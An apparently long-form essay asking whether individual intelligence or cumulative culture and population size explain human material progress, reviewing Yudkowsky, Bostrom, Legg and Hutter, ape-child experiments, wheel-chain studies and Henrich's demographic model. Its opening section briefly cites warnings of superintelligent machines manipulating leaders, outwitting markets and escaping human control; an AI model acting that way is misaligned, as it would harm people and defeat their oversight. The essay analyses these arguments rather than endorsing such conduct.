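# Does Intelligence Explain Human Material Progress, and Can More of It Be Put to Good Ends?

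## The claim that intelligence built civilisation, and what it would take to show it

No other animal smelts metal, vaccinates its young or sends messages across an ocean. A common explanation is that humans are more intelligent than other animals, and much writing about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from there. If intelligence gave people everything from wheat fields to telephone networks, the reasoning goes, then more intelligent machines could achieve far more and do far more damage. Other explanations credit the slow build-up of shared knowledge, the number of people, good institutions or cheap energy. Which explanation is right affects what to expect from more intelligent machines.

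The claim is about material progress, meaning lasting growth in what people can produce, build, transport and communicate. Whether people also became happier or kinder is a separate question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a quotable version of the claim in *The Power of Intelligence*, which MIRI publishes. He begins five million years ago, with predators growing claws and prey growing shells in an arms race that nobody wins. Then a soft-bodied species appears, without armour or venom. An observer would have laughed at the idea that it might cut stone, melt metal or alter DNA, since its fingers are too weak to cut stone and far too big to handle DNA. It eventually did all three. Yudkowsky concludes that "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed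 fire." He means that a single general faculty did work for which evolution would otherwise have needed a separate organ each time. He admits that science has not settled how the trick works, but replies that not understanding a power is no evidence against it.

In a 2014 article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence." They used this premise, without arguing for it, to suggest that AI tools that magnify intelligence might help end war, disease and poverty.

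The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest of the three versions of the premise. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that humans owe their dominant position to capabilities of the brain that other animals lack, and that a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could also become very powerful. In his account, fairly small changes in brain size and wiring gave our ancestors a leap in cognitive ability, which let them think abstractly, share complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations. Better technology followed, then farming and denser populations. More people had more ideas, and density helped the ideas spread. This is close to what the researchers Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call the collective brain, a population of connected learners whose size and links set its rate of innovation. So in Bostrom's version intelligence starts the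 process, but much of the later progress comes from accumulated knowledge and larger, denser populations.

Bostrom also reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled in size every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming and then roughly 140 times faster again with industry, and nobody proposes that brains improved by anything like that much.

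### From past progress to future benefit

Put together, the hopeful version of the argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence caused past material progress.
2. More intelligence would cause more of it.
3. People can steer that greater intelligence toward good ends.
4. So building it could bring very large benefits.

These authors don't number the steps, but they all rely on the first two and are less sure of the third. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who understood intelligence deeply enough could "create and shape that power", but he also calls it far more dangerous than electricity. Hawking and his co-authors write that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. Bostrom takes comfort in the fact that humans get to make the first move.

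The second step combines two claims, that extra intelligence yields extra food, medicine, bridges and so on, and that it yields still more intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good made the second claim in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom reproduces. He argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a better machine than itself, and so on. This claim depends on what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much mental labour capable of producing better minds is gained by investing in computing power or better algorithms. Human history provides little evidence about those returns, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. It bears much more directly on the first claim, which concerns the marginal returns to intelligence,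 or how much more people achieve when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed.

Warnings of catastrophe accept the same first two steps but deny the third, which reverses the conclusion. Bostrom compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the Independent article describes machines that could outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and invent weapons people cannot understand. The first two steps do not establish the third, since according to the orthogonality thesis almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. David Klotz, a critic of the whole line of thought, takes a gloomier view. He argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) that the danger lies in general intelligence itself, because it may be the only biological strategy that threatens its owner with extinction, and that even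 a machine with the intended goals would carry that danger.

Someone who thinks institutions and energy drove most of human material progress has a reason to expect less from a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking), including fewer miracle cures and fewer disasters. Both sides tend to miss that this doubt weakens the pessimists' case as well as the optimists'.

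Refuting step one would not by itself refute step two either. Bostrom says he places little weight on the pattern of past growth and has stronger reasons for taking machine intelligence seriously. A new kind of mind might have effects that human minds never had. Step one does, however, supply the only large body of evidence about what intelligence has done so far.

### Two meanings of intelligence

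Step one could be a discovery or a truism, depending on how we define intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines six leading candidates and reports that no definition has won wide agreement. Two senses of the word matter here.

The broad one comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they collected ten definitions by psychologists and others and looked for what these had in common. They found an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success (which implies a goal), and an emphasis on learning (which implies that the environment holds surprises). They combined the three into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they made it exact. Imagine placing an agent π in every computable environment μ, each of which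 hands out rewards, and write V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect there. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a practical test of it.

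Goal-achieving intelligence here means the ability of any system, whether a person, a group or a machine, to reach its goals in many environments.

The narrow sense is individual intelligence, one mind's ability to solve new problems, as measured by reasoning tests or compared across species. It is closer to what psychologists study. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a very general mental capability involving reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. They see no conflict with their own definition, but they treat intelligence as the *effect* of capacities like these, whichever ones an agent happens to have. This distinction matters a good deal for step one.

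If step one uses the broad sense of intelligence, the ability to reach goals in many environments, it explains almost nothing. Humans have reached goals in deserts, on ice sheets and on the Moon, so by definition they have a great deal of this ability. Calling it the cause of those achievements is like explaining a runner's wins by her ability to win races. The explanation is not completely empty, because a species could have the ability and never use it, or want nothing that requires a steelworks.

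The broad sense has a second defect as a tool for history. It covers groups and their equipment, so a society that inherits steel, maps and printed books scores higher than one that lacks them, even if babies in both are born with the same brains. The rise in "intelligence" then includes the progress it is supposed to explain. Legg and Hutter accept something very like this. In response to an imaginary machine that succeeds only by looking up answers in a gigantic table, they say they do not care how an agent succeeds. That is reasonable for engineers, but such a table is only stored knowledge, and the main historical dispute is about how much credit belongs to stored knowledge and how much to the minds that use it.

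With the narrow sense, step one can turn out false, since two populations might have equal scores on reasoning tests and very unequal technology, or the reverse. But the narrow sense has its own problems. Many standard tests mix what the psychologist Raymond Cattell called fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity for dealing with new problems, with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has picked up. These tests include questions on vocabulary and arithmetic as well as puzzles. Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker continues a pattern of shapes, depend less on knowledge. An IQ score also only ranks a person against a reference group, so it can't be used to compare a modern adult with an ape, or with anyone who died before testing began.

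Writers also shift from one sense to the other by defining intelligence broadly. In Klotz's reconstruction of the standard story of human dominance, general intelligence includes abstract thought, causal reasoning, language and cumulative cultural learning. Under that definition, anyone who credits culture also credits intelligence, so the disagreement is settled without any evidence. It seems better to treat cumulative culture (knowledge and tools improved over generations beyond what one person could invent alone) as separate, and then ask how far individual intelligence explains it. Chen describes a precedent in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who found that disputes about probability had confused degree of confirmation with long-run frequency, and that the disputants could make little progress until they said which one they meant.

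"Intelligence" can refer to a bundle of correlated abilities and still be a useful explanation, because such a bundle can be a cause, though it takes evidence to show how large a cause it is. The Astral Codex Ten essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares the concept with strength: people can truthfully call a boxer stronger than a grandmother without believing in a pure essence of strength, because people who are better at one feat of lifting tend to be better at others. Scores on different mental tests are also correlated, and the psychologist Charles Spearman named this correlation *g*.

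### What makes the difference

Two neighbouring fields get the same sunlight, but only one is irrigated, and it yields three times as much. Sunlight is necessary for the crop but not sufficient, since nothing grows on sunlit bare rock. It explains none of the difference in yield, because both fields get the same amount. Sunlight may explain nearly all of the difference between a field and a cave, however, so the explanation of a difference depends on what the things being compared have in common.

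"Intelligence built civilisation" could be any of these three kinds of claim. It is hard to dispute that some high level of individual intelligence was necessary, and Yudkowsky's lions and wolves support this well. It is much less plausible that intelligence was sufficient. A reader commenting under the LessWrong post *disentangling competence and intelligence* points out that someone with a weak will can be highly intelligent and still fail to reach their goals. The writer Magnus Vinding similarly grants in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) that differences in IQ matter in many contexts, but he counts cognitive abilities as only one part of what lets people achieve their goals.

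Yudkowsky answers this sort of objection by writing that people say intelligence is no match for a gun, as if guns had grown on trees, and ask where an AI would get money, as if the first humans had found banknotes in the forest. Minds did produce both, but it took many minds over many centuries, each starting from what earlier ones had left. A brilliant person alone on a savanna could not have produced a rifle by intelligence alone. The reply shows that intelligence contributed to guns and money, but not how much of the later growth came from better minds and how much from better starting points.

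To get further, one has to say which difference needs explaining. Four contrasts cover most of the ground:

- Humans and other apes. Individual intelligence is the obvious suspect here, though it has company. Bostrom's own list of what changed includes upright posture and opposable thumbs, even if he calls the changes to the brain crucial.
- People 10,000 years ago, when farming was under way in some places, and people 100,000 years ago, when it was not. Both belonged to *Homo sapiens*, a species that Klotz dates back roughly 300,000 years. Nobody can test either group. The LessWrong post *How minimal is our intelligence?*, which asks how far the timing of civilisation depended on the IQ of the species, has to work from the brain sizes of fossils and the dates at which technologies became common. Skull volume is a crude stand-in for reasoning.
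- Britain as it industrialised and other societies of the same period. All of them had human brains, so an explanation from individual intelligence would need a difference between populations, or in what the ablest people spent their time on. Coal, wages, institutions and accumulated know-how are all rivals.
- More and less able individuals within one society. They share most of the same tools and books, which makes this the easiest place to isolate individual intelligence. Vinding's correspondent relies on this contrast when he argues that the mathematician John von Neumann achieved far more than an average brain could have.

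An explanation that works for one comparison may not work for another. Von Neumann's record is evidence about why some people achieve more than others who have access to the same knowledge, but it is little evidence about why that knowledge grew.

For any of the four, a convincing case would need a measure of intelligence that does not come from the achievements themselves, evidence that the two sides differ on it, and a way to control for rival factors. Klotz's main objection concerns the first requirement. He argues that people define success by what intelligence produces, such as technology and control of the environment, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. If success meant persistence, horseshoe crabs would do better than humans, having existed for more than 450 million years. The objection is sound against the claim that intelligence makes a species *successful*.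 It is weaker against a claim about material progress, which specifies its outcome in advance and does not imply that this outcome is the only one worth having.

### Skill times knowledge

An invented example shows how one set of facts can support both "intelligence was indispensable" and "intelligence explains little of the growth". Suppose that a society's output is

output = skill × stored knowledge,

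where skill is what a mind can work out for itself and stored knowledge is the stock of techniques that people inherit. Both start at 1. Over a long period skill doubles and knowledge grows fiftyfold, so output rises from 1 to 100.

Subtraction gives no stable estimate of how much of the rise comes from skill, because the result depends on whether skill or knowledge grows first. Suppose output rises from 1 to 100 because skill doubles it and knowledge multiplies it by 50. If skill grows first, output goes from 1 to 2, and skill gets credit for 1 of the 99 added units, or about 1%. If knowledge grows first, output goes from 1 to 50, skill then doubles it to 100, and skill gets credit for 50 of the 99, or just over 50%.

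Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logarithms of 2 and 50 are about 0.30 and 1.70, which add up to 2, the logarithm of 100. On this scale, skill accounts for about 15% of the rise and knowledge for about 85%. Yet if skill falls to zero, so does output, however large the stock of knowledge.

The share explained by skill depends on the comparison. If two people in the later society both draw on knowledge of 50, but one has skill 1 and the other has skill 2, they produce 50 and 100, and skill accounts for the whole gap.

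The 15% also depends on treating the two factors as separate, and they may not be. Suppose that knowledge accumulates only in populations whose skill has passed 1.5. Then the doubling of skill set off the fiftyfold growth in knowledge, and without that doubling output would have stayed near 1. The calculation would still assign skill 15%. This scenario roughly matches Bostrom's account, in which a leap in cognitive ability makes accumulation possible. Influence could also run the other way. If schooling and number systems make people better at reasoning, then part of the doubling in skill comes from stored knowledge, and 15% is too high. No calculation on the totals can distinguish these cases. That takes evidence about how knowledge accumulates and what people must be able to do to pass it on.

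Intelligence could account for a small share of past progress and still bring a large return in the future. Doubling skill at the start would have added 1 unit of output, while doubling it again at the end, with knowledge at 50, would add 100. The more a society knows, the more it gains in absolute terms from greater skill in using that knowledge, so a historian who gives intelligence 15% of the credit could consistently expect a great deal from a more intelligent machine. This assumes that output is skill multiplied by knowledge. If output also depended on something that neither could speed up, such as the time a crop takes to ripen, the second doubling might add much less than 100.

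## Experiments on apes, children and adults

Researchers disagree about how humans came to have so much more technology than other animals. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby say that humans live in a "cognitive niche", meaning that they understand cause and effect well enough to invent traps, poisons and shelters as they need them, much faster than their prey can evolve defences. Pinker adds that language and cooperation let people trade what they have worked out. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson say that humans live in a "cultural niche". They argue that nobody could invent a kayak from scratch in one lifetime, so people survive mainly by learning techniques that others have improved over many generations, often without knowing why the techniques work. If output is skill multiplied by stored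 knowledge, Pinker's side stresses skill and Henrich's stresses stored knowledge.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, state the cultural case boldly. The human lineage gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and they think natural selection favoured the extra neurons for learning from other people and passing on knowledge, "not for individually solving problems." They quote Pinker as an example of the opposing view, that an invention comes about when somebody "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity".

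If humans simply have more individual intelligence than apes, small children should do better than apes on every kind of problem, even before they go to school. If humans are mainly specialists in learning from each other, small children should be far ahead of apes on social problems and roughly level on the rest.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year. Each ape and child did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days.

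Ten of the tasks were physical. They included finding a reward after an experimenter had moved it, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six were social, such as solving a problem after watching a demonstration, or working out what someone was trying and failing to do. The average shares of correct responses were:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
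|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (what others see or intend) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to acquire everything else. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Tomasello and Moll (2010) drew the same lesson, that the difference between humans and apes is not a simple matter of "more cerebral horsepower". (Michael Tomasello was also one of the authors of the 2007 study.)

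The tie on causality depends on one of the scale's four tasks. The children beat the chimpanzees on the other three, which required a judgement before any action, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. The fourth was a single trial with the stick, on which 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded and only 23% of the children. Because each task counts equally toward the scale, this trial cancels the children's lead of about 16 percentage points on the other three.

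Herrmann and colleagues noticed the pattern and offered a second interpretation of their results. A general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's intentions, may be what sets humans apart. They still thought it plausible that this ability first evolved for understanding other minds and later extended to physical problems. Even so, this interpretation is much closer to Pinker's view than their main conclusion is.

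About two-thirds of the social gap comes from the social-learning scale, which consisted of three short trials. The "twice as high" figure therefore depends heavily on those trials, although without them the children would still lead by around 20 points and the pattern would still be lopsided.

Tomasello and Moll add that the scores showed no *g*, the correlation across mental tests found in people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because tasks with one or three trials measure individuals very roughly, and rough measurements can hide a real correlation. In all three species, the individuals who were better at holding back an impulse also did better on the physical tasks, which is one hint of something general.

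A larger problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, with most of their mental growth still ahead of them. Herrmann and colleagues chose that age so that schooling and written numbers could not affect the scores, and they credit culture with much of what comes later. But the children could have tied with the chimpanzees at that age because human brains mature more slowly and develop further. The study is good evidence that humans do not start out ahead on everything, but it provides little evidence of how much of an adult's reasoning comes from other people.

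### Apes in a human test

Unlike the apes, the children grew up in human families. Humans also designed and ran the tests, so only the children learned from demonstrations by their own species. Any difference in scores could therefore come from the subjects' species, their upbringing or the species of the experimenter.

Herrmann and colleagues had answers to some of this. Earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that a human partner lowered the apes' scores, and the apes had grown up in close contact with human carers. They were also bolder than the children around new objects and people, and their boldness was unrelated to their social scores, so shyness in a strange situation can't explain the gap.

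None of these answers deals with upbringing, however. A sanctuary chimpanzee has had years of contact with people who feed it, but it has not been spoken to, pointed at and corrected all day long, as a child has. In one of the communication tasks, the subject had to gesture to the experimenter to get a hidden reward, and all three species scored between 72% and 74%. Apes whose carers bring them food may have had plenty of practice at this. If so, some of the remaining gap might shrink with practice too. Completely separating the effects of upbringing from those of species would require raising apes as children and raising children without people, and the second would be unethical.

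Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live in human households. So the social tasks partly measure how attuned an animal is to humans. Dogs have not built up any technology either, which suggests that this attunement is not enough without the ability to use what one learns.

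### Building on what others have done

Cumulative culture requires individuals to copy a solution, add to it, and adopt one another's additions. In *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) looked for this process in groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. They gave each group a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the one before, and longer sequences of actions earned better rewards. The groups stayed together around the box, so a discovery by one member could spread to the rest.

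The advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or capuchins. The children told each other what to do, imitated each other and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help tended to get further. This is a correlation, so the more capable children may have attracted more help. But the cultural account predicts this kind of result, in which a group gets further because its members pass on what they learn.

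Chimpanzees may also be held back by sticking with what they know. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers trained chimpanzees to get a food token out of a box by a laborious method, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that watched a knowledgeable individual did switch, and a majority of these later combined parts of what they had learned. So the chimpanzees could learn a better method, but few adopted it while the old one still worked. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, researchers taught American children aged three to five an inefficient solution to a puzzle box, and most switched once they saw a more efficient one.

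This finding fits both sides of the dispute, because dropping a habit for a better one requires paying attention to other people and noticing that the new way is better.

### Animals that learn what they could not invent

Two experiments from 2024 provide strong evidence that some nonhuman animals can learn from others something too difficult to discover alone, which many researchers had long thought only humans could do.

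Alice Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box that a bee could open only in two steps, with no reward after the first. Bees left to themselves never solved it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. A third of the untrained bees that watched these demonstrators learned the whole sequence without getting a reward for the first step.

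In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box and everything they needed to operate it. After three months, none had succeeded. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others picked up the skill.

These results fit with earlier ones. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) discuss a study in which bumblebees learned to pull a string for food. Hardly any bee could invent the technique, but it spread from one bee that knew it to most of a colony's foragers. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that many animals lack innovations worth copying more than they lack the ability to copy. In both 2024 experiments, the human researchers supplied the innovation.

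Some wild animals also appear to learn techniques from one another. Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, give the example of dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, some of which wear sponges on their beaks while they probe the sea floor for food. Daughters appear to learn this from their mothers. The primatologist Christophe Boesch goes further and argues that wild chimpanzees have cumulative culture, on the grounds that their techniques for cracking nuts and for extracting honey and termites look like local additions to a shared repertoire. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* presents his case but notes that he infers this history from present-day differences, since nobody saw the additions happen.

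In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman conclude that other species also accumulate culture and transmit it faithfully, so neither ability can explain why human culture is so powerful. They find that only human culture has no visible limit on what it can produce. A chimpanzee group may improve its way of fishing for termites, but it won't go on to make nets, boats and contracts.

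Morgan and Feldman suspect that the explanation lies in how people think, particularly in their ability to plan long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals. They offer this only as a hypothesis, but if correct, it would bring individual intelligence back into the explanation of culture itself.

### The wheel experiment

Adults can improve on each other's work in a laboratory within an hour or two. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reviews experiments in which Caldwell and Millen had people take turns making paper aeroplanes, or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay. Later builders' planes flew further and their towers were taller, although each builder had the same amount of time. But we can't tell from such results whether the later builders knew why their designs were better.

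In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment from Lille that measured both the product and what its makers understood. It went like this:

1. A student faces a wheel with four spokes at the top of a sloping track. Each spoke carries a weight with 12 possible positions, which gives 20,736 different wheels.
2. The student picks the positions on a computer. An experimenter sets up the real wheel and lets it roll about a metre, and the student sees its speed. Each student gets five tries.
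3. The student then looks at ten pairs of wheels and predicts which of each pair is faster. This is the test of causal understanding, meaning knowledge of why a tool or practice works, as opposed to how to copy it.
4. The next student sees the last two wheels and their speeds, and takes over. Five students make a chain, and there were 14 chains.

The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how much of a push it gets at the start. It spins more easily when the weights are close to the hub. Moving the top and right-hand weights outward makes the wheel start off-balance, which gives it a better initial push but also makes it harder to spin, so the fastest wheels are a compromise between the two.

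The average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the fifth, which closed around seven-tenths of the gap to the maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve: the first students got 4.6 questions out of ten right and the fifth got 4.5. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give 3.3.

In a second set of 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next student. This made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, while 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

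The results show that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better, but not that people improved it blindly. Students in both conditions concentrated on wheels whose centre of mass lay in the middle or toward the upper right, the quadrant that gives a good start. Derex and his colleagues said the intuitions behind these choices certainly sped up the improvement, but they couldn't tell whether the intuitions came from an innate feel for physics, experience or school.

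The experiment also never gave one person the 25 tries that each chain of five people shared. One person with that many tries might have built as good a wheel or a better one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about understanding than about what people gain by passing a design from person to person.

### The case for technical reasoning

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon thought that the Lille result was an artefact of the test. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud had argued that researchers who study culture pay too much attention to social skills and overlook what they call technical reasoning, people's ability to reason about the physical world.

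*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* is the Lyon group's account of what they did next. For each pair of wheels, the Lille students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", but "no difference" was never right. Students might reasonably have assumed that each answer was correct about a third of the time, and so lost about three points out of ten. This flaw would have lowered scores at every position in the chain, so it couldn't by itself produce flat scores along the chain, but it could shrink a real rise until it was too small to see.

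Osiurak's group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the faulty option, and added a control group of people who never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. The peer-review file for the published article is 177 pages long, which suggests how contested the point was.

The rise doesn't show that understanding caused the speed, because people late in a chain get to watch fast wheels and could have learned from them. Better evidence comes from chain experiments in which people with stronger technical reasoning produced better results. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* (Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these experiments in support of the Lyon view. They bear more directly on the claim about individual intelligence because they compare more and less able people on the same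 task.

The Lyon group's later experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, tested technical reasoning against blind copying. Participants received only partial or degraded information about the previous design. The system still improved, understanding rose, and the designs in different chains became more alike. Pure copying would tend to pass on the gaps and errors, so participants seem to have worked out what was missing.

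Bluet and colleagues also looked for technical reasoning in the brain by scanning people as they watched videos of tool-making. A network that the team associates with technical reasoning became active when a person in the video made a tool or taught how to make one. The hypothesis predicted that the network would also become active when participants saw only the tool at different stages, but it did not. The team suspects that looking for a few seconds was too unlike real reverse engineering. In any case, activity in a brain region shows that people were engaging with the task, but not that they understood it.

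A third team repeated the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and found the same general trends as in Lille and Lyon (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They asked some participants to explain their reasoning aloud, and had others pass on their two best wheels instead of their last two. In every condition, the chains came close to the maximum speed by the fourth person. Most people's first try was slightly slower than what they had inherited, which suggests that they began by experimenting for themselves. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the task records what people do, not how they think, and that it cannot separate social learning from causal reasoning because the two are too entangled.

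Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that Osiurak's side has not made clear whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning applied to tools. If it is ordinary reasoning, she writes, the evidence shows only that people in present-day Western cultures tend to use their general reasoning abilities when they deal with tools. This is a fair objection to a theory about a dedicated mental faculty, but it weakens much less the claim that individual intelligence drives technology, because that claim is about ordinary reasoning. Heyes also says the other side has never explained what goes on in the mind when people copy.

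### Cognitive niche or cultural niche

The Lille experiment is a serious problem for the view that technology can improve only if its makers understand it better. Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides need only claim that understanding makes improvement faster or takes it further, and the Lille students' sensible guesses suggest that it does. The Lyon experiments refute the idea that understanding never grows along a chain, but Boyd, Richerson and Henrich likewise don't need that idea. They mainly claim that no single person could have produced a bow or a kayak, and a four-spoked wheel is too simple to test this.

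The comparison with toddlers and the puzzle-box study favor the cultural side, since both suggest that children's advantage comes early and is largest where they can learn from someone. The details support the cognitive side, especially the children's lead on three of the four causality tasks, and so do the animal experiments, in which the animals copied well enough but fell short on invention. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, their reply to Osiurak and Reynaud, Derex and Boyd agree that humans engage in complex reasoning. But they object that the technical-reasoning account ignores the time and energy each person would need to acquire skills without abilities for learning from others. The objection seems right, because a person who could work out how to make a bow in ten years would still be much better off with a teacher.

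Both sides can accept that accumulation takes innovation as well as social learning, and *It's not who you know*, a 2026 study of children, describes it the same way. How much each contributes is still an open question, and none of these experiments measures it.

Birch and Heyes suggest that both camps may be wrong about where the social skills came from. In their account, genetic evolution gave our ancestors general improvements, such as better working memory, stronger self-control and more powerful learning by association. The specialised skills of imitation and mind-reading then developed through culture, much as literacy did later. Birch and Heyes present this as a hypothesis worth testing. If it is right, general intelligence came first and made the rest possible, but most of the skills people now use to learn from each other are themselves knowledge inherited through culture. Skill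 would then be even harder to separate from stored knowledge.

### Short tasks and long histories

A student in Lille chose among 20,736 wheels, knew that speed was the goal and saw the result within seconds. Inventors rarely have any of these advantages. Someone who tries a new way of storing grain may wait a year for the result, and may never learn whether the method or a dry winter caused it. People outside the laboratory also have much stronger reasons to stick with what already works, because a failed boat can drown its crew, while a failed wheel cost a student roughly two euros.

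The chains were also only five people long, too short to show whether a skill survives the death of its best practitioners or what happens when only a handful of people know it. Other experiments get closer to this question by varying the size of the group. In Gothenburg, there was hardly any speed left to gain by the fourth person, whereas the technologies that matter for material progress kept creating new things to improve.

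Nearly all the adults in the wheel experiments were university students who had years of schooling and had grown up around bicycles and cars, so their individual reasoning was already partly a product of culture. Heyes warns against treating such people as typical of other societies, let alone of the Stone Age. She cites evidence that children in Vanuatu copy the useless steps in a demonstration more faithfully than American children do, so the balance between copying and reasoning may depend on where someone grew up.

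The most important difference is that the students did not have to invent anything. Derex and his colleagues supplied the wheel, the track, the weights and the goal, and the students only had to adjust four sliders. Much of the history of technology consists of this kind of adjustment, but somebody also had to think of putting a load on wheels, and no chain in Lille, Lyon or Gothenburg had the chance to make an invention like that.

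## Models and tests of how population size and transmission affect technology

When the best boat-builder in a small community dies, the community keeps only what her pupils managed to learn. If she had hundreds of pupils, one of them is probably as good as she was, but with only three, probably none is. Several models of how technology grows and shrinks start from this observation. They support the rival view that technology depends mainly on how many people learn from each other and much less on how clever each of them is.

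### The collective brain

Henrich and Muthukrishna use the term "collective brain" to describe a whole population as the inventor. People copy neighbours who seem successful, make mistakes while copying, occasionally have a good idea, and combine things they learned from different people. Whatever works tends to spread. A larger population produces more mistakes and ideas to choose from, and more contact between people spreads them further.

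*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes 27 Americans who set out in 1854 to find a canal route across Panama and ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they could not replace their fishhook when it broke, and they failed to make the spears and canoes that the Cuna used every day. Monkeys lived well in the same forest, but the men poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and six had died by the time a British party with Cuna guides found the rest.

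The story shows how little a group of capable adults can work out for themselves in a hurry, but not what they would have worked out in ten years. The first people to settle that forest, like them, must have arrived without local knowledge.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the boat-builder's problem into an equation. Suppose that N people each try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Two numbers describe how the copying goes:

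- α is how far the most common copy falls short of the original. Skills that are hard to learn have a large α.
- β is how widely the copies scatter. It is large when people who watch the same thing draw very different conclusions.

The copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Because of that tail, the average copy is slightly better than the most common one, and the average loss is α − 0.577β. (The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve.)

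Henrich derives his result from a general accounting identity in evolutionary theory, but there is a shorter route:

1. The most common outcome for a pupil is a skill α below the master's.
2. The best of N pupils is, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above that most common outcome. Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows slowly: it is about 4.6 for 100 pupils and 6.9 for 1,000.
3. So the best pupil differs from the master by −α + β(0.577 + ln N).
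4. Everyone in the next generation copies this pupil, so the average skill of the population changes by the same amount.

Writing Δz̄ for the change in average skill per generation gives

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves when the right-hand side is positive and decays when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

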